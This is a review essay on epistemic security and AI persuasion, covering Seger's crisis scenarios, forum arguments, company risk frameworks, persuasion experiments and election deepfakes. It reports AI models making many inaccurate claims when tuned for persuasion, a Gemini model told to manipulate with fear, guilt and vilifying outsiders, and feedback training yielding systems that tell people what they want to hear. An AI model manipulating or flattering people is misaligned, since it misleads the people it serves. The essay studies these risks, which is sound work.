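# Epistemic security and AI persuasion in writing on AI risk since 2020

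## How the worry about collective reasoning entered AI risk writing

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which its members produce reliable information, share it, judge it and use it to make decisions. Since about 2020, people who write about severe risks from artificial intelligence have argued that AI could damage this ability in three ways: by persuading better than people do, by producing large amounts of fabricated media, and by giving whoever runs the AI systems control over information. The most extreme outcome they worry about is epistemic collapse, in which people can no longer agree on facts or tell which sources to trust, so collective decisions fail.

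The report that set out the idea appeared two years before ChatGPT, and AI was only part of its subject.

### Crises that people cannot respond to together

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, called a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes of producing, distributing, acquiring and assessing reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a society fails to meet it when its means of correcting false beliefs stop working, not merely when some of its members hold such beliefs.

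Seger and colleagues ran workshops on invented but plausible crises to find where outside attacks and internal weaknesses would keep people from deciding in time. They identified four trends. Adversaries can interfere with decisions more easily than before, and so can "blunderers", who mislead without meaning to. Information is so abundant that attention is scarce, and those who compete for it trade off truth against catching people's eye. Insular communities form quickly, last, and reject whatever challenges their accepted views. The technologies that produce and relay information make it harder to judge whether any single source is trustworthy. None of these trends depends on AI, though AI could plausibly worsen each one. The researchers also warned against a separate fix for every threat, because fixing one can worsen another. For instance, a platform that deletes false posts may confirm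 an insular group's suspicion that outsiders are hiding something.

Muddled information can lead to catastrophe by making it harder for people to coordinate. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* (2022) asks readers to imagine receiving a text message that warns of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, in a world so full of bots and fakes that they first suspect a hoax. People who receive conflicting information reach conflicting conclusions and fail to act together. Distrust of experts breaks down the channels that would carry instructions, and distrust of outsiders undermines cooperation between groups. Governments may also miss a danger while it is still small, because a noisy information environment hides it or an adversary has diverted their attention. False reports can also cause harm when there is no real danger. In 2017, a scuffle between two men on a London Underground platform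 set off a stampede at Oxford Circus after false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter.

Seger's main real-world example is COVID-19, when false cures and conspiracy theories spread and the public response fragmented. The example shows misinformation and poor coordination occurring together, but it is weaker evidence that one caused the other, because people also had disagreements about tradeoffs and values that better information would not have settled.

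A year later, in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) made a more careful case for treating the problem as a global catastrophic risk (GCR). Seger argues that the threshold is rising, meaning the level of epistemic security a society needs in order to prepare for the crises it faces. A society could be better informed than any before it and still fall short, if its crises demand faster and wider cooperation than earlier ones did. The argument does not depend on the present situation being dire or on threats getting much worse, so a finding that misinformation has not grown would not refute it. However, the argument is hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of the threshold or of how far below it a society is.

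AI plays a larger part in the newer work. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts to build four new scenarios. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes them: a run on British banks, a chemical attack blamed on a minority with the help of deepfakes (AI-made footage of real people doing or saying things they did not), a legal system overwhelmed by unverifiable evidence, and a foreign power that exploits its control of digital infrastructure. In the banking scenario, hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about the banks for months. Small, real thefts then come to light and look like proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures speed the panic, and when one bank asks the Treasury for help, the public takes the request as confirmation.

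As a precedent, Seger cites Metro Bank, a solvent bank that suffered withdrawals in 2019 after false rumours on WhatsApp. A falling share price and a messaging app were enough for those rumours to take hold, so the case makes the bank run believable, but how much AI would contribute is still a guess. In the accompanying report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), the experts settled on seven areas for government action. Managing AI risk is one of them, and others include local news, media literacy and cybersecurity.

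Seger also says this kind of exercise has predicted events successfully. According to *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, a 2018 scenario included a global pandemic with disinformation and speculation about its origin. The match with COVID-19 is striking, but many planners were already considering a pandemic, and a fair assessment would also count the scenarios that didn't happen.

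### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Democracies depend on persuasion by candidates, campaigners and columnists, and few people would object to a chatbot that used sound evidence to talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines. Most of the worry in AI risk writing is about manipulation, but some is about honest persuasion too, if one company or government came to do most of the persuading.

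The line between fair persuasion and manipulation is unclear in practice. A speaker can mislead by carefully selecting true facts, and an appeal to fear is fair when the danger is real. The line is even harder to draw for machines, because manipulation in the everyday sense seems to require intentions, and some researchers deny that language models have any. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a way to avoid this problem when defining deception, a related idea. A system counts as deceptive whenever its outputs are false or lead people to false beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. Researchers can then avoid making claims about machine minds, but they risk losing analytical tools that depend on such claims. The definition also counts honest errors as deception, such as a weather forecast that turns out to be wrong.

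### Two forum posts

AI risk writers took up the subject at about the same time as Seger and colleagues, mostly on internet forums. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, expected persuasion technology to improve gradually and defences to improve with it, leaving collective reasoning somewhat worse off. He said he was not predicting that AI propaganda would drive the world insane.

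Most of the tools were already familiar. "Analyzers" test and target messages, as political campaigns already do. "Feeders" choose what people read. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while "coaches" advise a human persuader on what to say next. Kokotajlo's list also included drugs that make people suggestible and inputs crafted to make an AI switch loyalties. The argument that persuaders would gain an advantage was based on feedback. Earlier propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals, whereas a system with access to millions of conversations could find out which sequence of arguments works on which sort of person. Language models were also making it easier to measure something as subtle as a user's ideology.

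Kokotajlo then predicted that ideological groups would use such tools both on their own members, to fortify them against rival ideologies, and on outsiders, to win converts. The likely result was fewer and more powerful ideologies, each harder to leave. When a reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became "stickier", Kokotajlo accepted the point. Either way, society would get worse at noticing and solving problems just when it had to deal with advanced AI. That made persuasion a risk factor, something that raises the odds of other disasters. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that it mattered more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

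The argument's weak point is its claim that better persuasion favours falsehood. If every side has powerful software for making arguments, the side with the truth may gain most. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, based on his impression, rather than any measurement, that two decades of internet use had not worked that way. Another reader objected that education also makes people better at arguing, yet nobody considers it a threat, and that what matters is how persuasive skill compares with the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo replied that recent gains in education were probably small compared with the effects of the internet, and the disagreement remained largely unresolved.

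Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, was more sceptical in 2021 and thought the effects of social media were probably overblown. Barnes also saw an evolutionary reason to doubt that a stranger could talk anyone into an important action in a short conversation, since people that easy to exploit would have fared badly. But Barnes had a more specific worry about AI companions, tutors and assistants. Friends and partners do change people's views, and their influence is limited by time, whereas an AI has unlimited time for each user. On this account a machine could shift opinion a great deal without arguing any better than an ordinary person.

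Barnes proposed definitions of two levels of AI persuasion. With "moderately competent" persuasion, a person who had used a companion bot for some months would have about a 50% chance of having bonded with it, and it would influence their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Whoever controlled the bot would choose the opinions it promoted. With "highly competent" persuasion, about half of people would trust the AI over their other sources after talking to it, even if they knew it might be lying.

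The most durable part of Barnes's argument is that companies that train on customer feedback may build systems that tell people what they want to hear, even with no propagandist involved. A developer can find out whether an answer persuaded someone by asking them, but needs an expert to find out whether it was correct. Barnes rated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failure, called the underlying probabilities very made-up, and wanted truthful assistants in wide use before persuasive ones arrived. One reader agreed that companion bots could matter a great deal, but thought cheaper censorship and propaganda twice as effective would be dangerous enough without any chatbots.

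### From a list entry to a chain of steps

By 2022 the research literature had a name for the worry, "eroded epistemics". Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* among eight hazards that could contribute to existential risk, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In a few sentences, they wrote that states and parties already use technology to spread their views, and that strong AI could let them tailor disinformation to each person. Strong AI could also produce arguments of its own that "invoke primal human responses and inflame crowds". Both uses might harm collective decisions, moral progress and agreement on basic reality. Hendrycks and Mazeika labelled all eight hazards speculative and cited no evidence for this one.

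Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) developed the entry into an argument under the heading "Persuasive AIs" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, written for a general audience. They begin with the 1890s, when American newspapers pushed for war with Spain because they expected sensational stories to sell. They argue that when falsehoods flood public sources, some people believe them and others stop trusting mainstream accounts altogether, and that both reactions do damage.

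The next concern is tailored disinformation. Social media bots had until recently relied on human operators or crude text generators, whereas new models could write personal messages to millions of users at once. This was sound in 2023 as a claim about cost and volume. The idea that tailoring would also make the messages much more convincing was conjecture, and experimenters have since tested it.

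Hendrycks and colleagues made an argument about trust close to Barnes's. Hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots sold as friends or lovers, and press accounts had partly attributed one man's suicide to his conversations with one. A bot with access to a user's secrets or email could use that information to persuade them, and whoever controls the bot could spread disinformation to users who regard it as a friend. People were already attached to chatbots in 2023, but Hendrycks and colleagues offered no case of anyone using that attachment to change political beliefs on a large scale.

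Hendrycks and colleagues next argued that AI could concentrate control over trusted information whether the best systems are scarce or widespread. If only a few organisations can build them, those few can spread their preferred account of events. If everyone has them, disinformation spreads so widely that people retreat to a handful of authorities. Reaching the same conclusion from opposite starting points is reason to be a little suspicious of the argument, because it is hard to see what would count against it. The second case also rests on a guess about behaviour. People swamped with lies might instead trust nobody, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest elsewhere in the same pages.

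The argument about censorship extends the one about control. Censorship could begin with well-meant fact-checking. An authoritarian government could then offer a fact-checker that earns trust by correcting ordinary misconceptions but gives false answers about the government's own human rights abuses. Even an honest fact-checker might leave the public so dependent on it that a fault or a hack would mislead everyone at once. These thought experiments show that such a design is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone had built one.

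At the end of the chain, people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI they talk to most. They withdraw into ideological camps, fearing that anything from outside is a sophisticated lie, and can no longer cooperate on shared problems, including existential risk from AI. This last step is why the topic belongs in a book about catastrophes. In 2023 it was also the most conjectural step, since it required all the earlier ones to happen and nothing to counteract them.

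Hendrycks and colleagues asked what could go wrong, and warned that some of the catastrophes they described were unlikely and some were incompatible with one another. They wrote fictional stories to make the dangers vivid, but the only story in the chapter on malicious use, which includes "Persuasive AIs", is about an extremist group that uses a leaked AI model to design a virus. They support the worry about persuasion with the general argument, some present-day facts and a few hypothetical cases, such as the dishonest fact-checker.

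### How companies and governments classify it

The worry entered official company policy in 2023 and has received uneven attention since. That December, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical", with "critical" for persuasion meaning that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

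In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It said it would deal with persuasion by other means, and pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. The change fits the framework's focus on severe harm, which OpenAI defines in terms of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow decline in public reasoning would be hard to measure in those terms.

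In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) called the removal of persuasion from the tracked categories the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. He thought the company saw the harms as mundane and reversible, and he doubted they would stay that way as models improved. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested. The two readings are compatible, because a ban on political manipulation governs what customers may do with a model, while a tracked category requires the company to find out what the model can do.

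Others moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a "harmful manipulation" threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Two months earlier, the European Union had published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists four risks that the makers of the most capable models must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

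OpenAI therefore works with two lists of risks, its own and the European code's. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit the code and a Californian transparency law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A company that has signed the code can drop persuasion from its own list but must still assess manipulation for European regulators.

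The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, lists "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. It treats the erosion of human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. The panel judged that, in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread.

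## Whether AI persuades better than people

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might have some very strange results. Superhuman persuasion means persuading more effectively than the best human persuaders under comparable conditions. The evidence available at the time gave the forecast little support. Huang and Wang had pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators changed people's views and behaviour about equally well. AI did worse at changing what people intended to do, according to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

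Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since led two much closer tests. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) compared AI models with one another to find out what makes them persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026 and later updated) tested AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

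### Measuring a change of mind

In the basic experiment, a participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, has a text conversation with a persuader who argues for it, and then rates it again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, whose members either have no persuasive conversation or chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points (pp). The control group lets researchers separate persuasion from the drift caused by asking people the same question twice.

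Suppose the persuaded group finishes at 62 on average and the control group at 51, an effect of 11 percentage points. Everyone in the persuaded group may have moved 11 points, or a fifth of them may have moved 55 points while the rest did not move.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

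Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made the effect larger. Personalisation, which Hendrycks and colleagues had worried about in 2023, added only 0.43 percentage points on average, although some versions of the AI knew a participant's age, party and reasons for their view. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a larger gain, about 1.6 percentage points.

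What developers do to a model after that initial training can matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 pp, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They built a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of freely available models, and it made one small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. So even if a developer restricts its largest models, other people can still get highly persuasive ones.

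The researchers also tried eight different instructions, and the most persuasive told the model to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an AI told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that political scientists developed for human persuaders, reframing an issue in moral terms and "deep canvassing", did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive.

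Many of the facts were wrong, however. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the AI claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With every factor set to maximize persuasion, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

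When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so this trade-off does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. Within a single conversation, neither truth nor falsehood seems to have much advantage, though Kokotajlo had expected better persuasion tools to favour falsehood.

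In a companion study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidates moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the change remained a month later. Shifts averaged around ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, and were also in double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The shift for Harris and Trump may have been smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about them. The chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick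 to facts. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on concealment.

### Against champions and professionals

None of this shows that AI beats a good human persuader. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of people to compete against it, and tried hard to give them a fair chance. Over four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

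The weakest group were ordinary online workers. A stronger group was made up of roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 people who competed in a three-week tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

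| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Even the best single human seems to have been less persuasive than AI, with an estimated effect of 9.9 pp compared with 13.9 pp.

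43 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

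The last experiment used money because participants give up nothing when they change a rating. They talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. That is a large gap in real behaviour, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, and skills learned over thousands of canvassing conversations may not carry over to a chat window.

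Other features of the set-up may also have favoured the AI. People could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The participants were all strangers to one another, and the listeners were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The result is solid for text conversations between strangers, but it only suggests that the same may be true of speech, or of persuaders the listener already trusts.

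### Speed, length and the number of claims

AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, give or take about 1.7.

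They attribute this to the number of claims made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Participants who talked to the restricted AI also rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. These ratings fell almost twice as far as ratings of how enjoyable or understanding the AI was.

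The speed test shows that AI's lead depended on writing more text faster, but it does not isolate the claims as the cause. The researchers changed length and delay together, and compared with a long, instant reply, a short, slow one also contains fewer distinct arguments, looks less impressive, and gives the reader time to think of objections. An experiment that varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed would better test whether the claims were the cause.

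The reported 54% increase amounts to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. Yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, or something besides claims may also contribute to persuasion.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Telling a model to rely on information did not reliably make it more persuasive. The instruction helped Claude and Grok models but made GPT models less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 won over about 17% of participants with a plain instruction and 13% when told to rely on information.

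Whether AI persuasion now counts as superhuman depends on whether speed is part of the skill. For a campaign choosing between chatbots and paid staff, it is, because the campaign can let the chatbots write at full speed. But the test offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that machines have discovered arguments no human could think of. When held to human length and pace, the AI was about as good as a well-coached champion debater. These results are also far below the "critical" level for persuasion in OpenAI's old framework.

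### From one conversation to a whole population

Most of the effect wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. A change that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months after the first donation test, the researchers could no longer detect that those who had talked to the AI donated more than the rest. An earlier follow-up, in the 2025 experiments, had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect survived after one month.

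If 5% of a country's population each had one conversation like those in the experiments, with every conversation favoring the same side and nobody else affected, average opinion in the country would immediately move by about 0.65 pp (5% of 12.9). Some months later, about 0.1 pp (5% of 1.9) would remain.

Those points measure attitudes, not votes. A person who moves from 20 to 33 on a tax policy still opposes it, while one who moves from 45 to 58 has changed sides but may vote on some other issue or stay at home. Opinions of well-known candidates also seem harder to shift. With the 2 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues found in the United States, the same 5% would immediately move the national average by 0.1 to 0.15 points. A smaller shift can decide a very close election, though an opposing campaign with its own chatbot would cancel some of the effect.

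Timing and repetition could change this estimate considerably. A campaign that reached people in the last days before a vote would get close to the immediate effect, since little of it would have decayed. If people had ten conversations, each with a lasting effect of 1.9 points, and the effects added up, they would shift by 19 points and the population average would move by almost 1 percentage point. If the later conversations only repeated the earlier arguments, the total effect might be barely larger than that of one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

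Sceptics reply that reach matters more than skill, because messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how convincing they are. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept this, noting that platforms use identity checks to control access, that attention is scarce, and that existing attitudes have always limited lasting change on a large scale. Their participants spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation because they were being paid. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, although research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

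The objection is strong against a campaign bot, which has to find strangers willing to discuss immigration for 15 minutes, but weaker against general-purpose chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to recruit them. The chatbots normally have no instructions to argue for one side, so the risk from them depends on what their suppliers choose to do.

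### Testing for manipulation

The experiments above provide little evidence about manipulation, because an honest list of facts and an appeal to panic can shift a rating by the same amount. Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements.

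The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. The researchers then checked whether people's beliefs had changed and whether they would act on them by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

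Another AI model searched the replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, and vilifying outsiders. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour equally well. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while vilifying outsiders and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings correlated with more. Causation could run the other way if, for example, the model appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

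The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where, without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing leanings less than the cards did. Results from India usually differed from those in the two Western countries, so a developer cannot assume that results from British voters hold for Indian investors. The test counts manipulative tactics and changed minds but does not establish whether the tactics caused the changes, so it does not show how many people the model manipulated.

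### Companion chatbots

None of the experiments described here tested the situation that worried Barnes, in which a companion bot gains influence over months. In the 2026 comparison, everyone talked to strangers. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance among the settings that still need study.

The existing evidence is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. In their donation experiment, after about ten minutes, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. A good first impression is different from trust built over months, and a long-term user might learn to discount a companion's opinions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people companion bots with or without a political leaning and following the participants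 for most of a year. They would need an ethics board to approve letting people grow attached to a bot designed to change their politics.

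## Fabricated media and what happened in elections

Unlike chatbots, which persuade by arguing with people, fabricated recordings and images could change voters' minds by giving them false evidence of what a candidate said or did. For that to affect an election, AI has to make fakes cheaper, so that people make more of them. More voters then have to see the fakes, and some have to believe them and vote differently as a result.

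The strongest evidence is that AI lowers the cost of production. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants told NOTUS that AI appeals to small campaigns that need many digital ads and lack a $200,000 production budget. Every step between making a fake and changing a vote can fail. Voters have limited time, so a thousand extra fakes may mostly compete with one another for attention. People who see a fake may recognise it or hear a correction. Those readiest to believe it often dislike the candidate already and were never going to vote for them.

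A fake's effect shrinks at each step between reaching voters and changing their votes. In an invented example, a fake reaches a quarter of voters, a tenth of those believe it, and one in twenty of the believers switches to the other candidate. Then 0.125% of all voters have switched, which changes the gap between the candidates by 0.25 percentage points. A fake with millions of viewers could therefore affect the result only in a very close race.

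### Forecasts and doubts before 2024

Dozens of countries held elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Most American adults feared that AI would spread misleading information during that year's elections, according to a poll that Fortune (2024) reported.

Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that such fears were overblown. Their main argument was that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so more supply would change little. False stories were plentiful before AI, yet most people saw few of them. Those who consumed a lot tended to be strongly partisan or to distrust mainstream institutions, and they went looking for such material. They also doubted that better quality would matter much, since a real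 photograph with a false caption is often enough to deceive people. And they expected tailored messages to disappoint, because a propagandist still has to get data on each voter and then get the voter's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments support them on tailoring.

Most research on who sees false news comes from wealthy democracies, so the argument about demand may be weaker where people have few reliable sources.

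The 2024 elections went roughly as the sceptics expected. PolitiFact singled out some AI-made images and videos in its fact-checks, but prominent people spread false claims widely without AI. Donald Trump repeatedly said that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and more than half of Americans told pollsters in October that they were concerned about noncitizens voting. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI, and that social, cultural and personal circumstances shape votes far more than AI-made content does.

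In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of producing a similar fake without AI, by hiring an impressionist or an image editor, and found that it was usually modest. They concluded that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand, which better control of AI would not solve.

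Kapoor and Narayanan took their cases from a collection assembled by the magazine WIRED, which leaves out any fake that nobody noticed. Counting incidents also gives a widely shared fake the same weight as one that a few hundred people saw. The review is good evidence that deepfakes were not yet doing much that older tricks couldn't do. It is weaker evidence about how deepfakes affected votes, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure.

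### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

People who take the threat more seriously usually cite the same few elections, and AI's part in them varies a lot.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The clip was hard to rebut because it appeared during a legally required silence before the vote, when the media and politicians were supposed to stop campaigning. Šimečka's party then lost by about five percentage points. It is well established that a fake existed and spread, but nobody has shown that it decided the result. De Nadal and Jančárik argued in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that the story of a stolen election leaves out Slovakia's low public trust and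 the false claims its own politicians had been making for years.

The New Hampshire case has the clearest evidence of AI use and the least sign of an effect. In January 2024 thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Some people may have stayed at home because of the call, but no one has measured how many.

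Romania is the most serious of these cases because its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, had come first in the opening round two weeks earlier, in November 2024. The court's ruling mentioned the improper use of artificial intelligence, but the intelligence files that the government released were mostly about other activity, such as a network of some 25,000 TikTok accounts and payments to influencers. They did not identify any AI-made video that had swayed voters. The case therefore involves suspected covert manipulation through a platform's recommendations, and AI's role in it remains unclear.

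### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns mostly avoided AI in their advertising in 2024 because they feared a backlash from the press and the public, but they used it openly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads in May 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the figures in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and again in October, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

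| Count published | Ads found | Spending | Share of ads from Republican side | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

For the whole of the 2024 campaign, the project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads. After the 2026 vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the final total at $187 million and said 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The 90% is probably their share of the spending. In October, the Republican side accounted for 81% of the ads but 88% of the spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). To reach 90% of the ads, Republicans would have had to release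 about 200 more in the last three weeks while everyone else released none.

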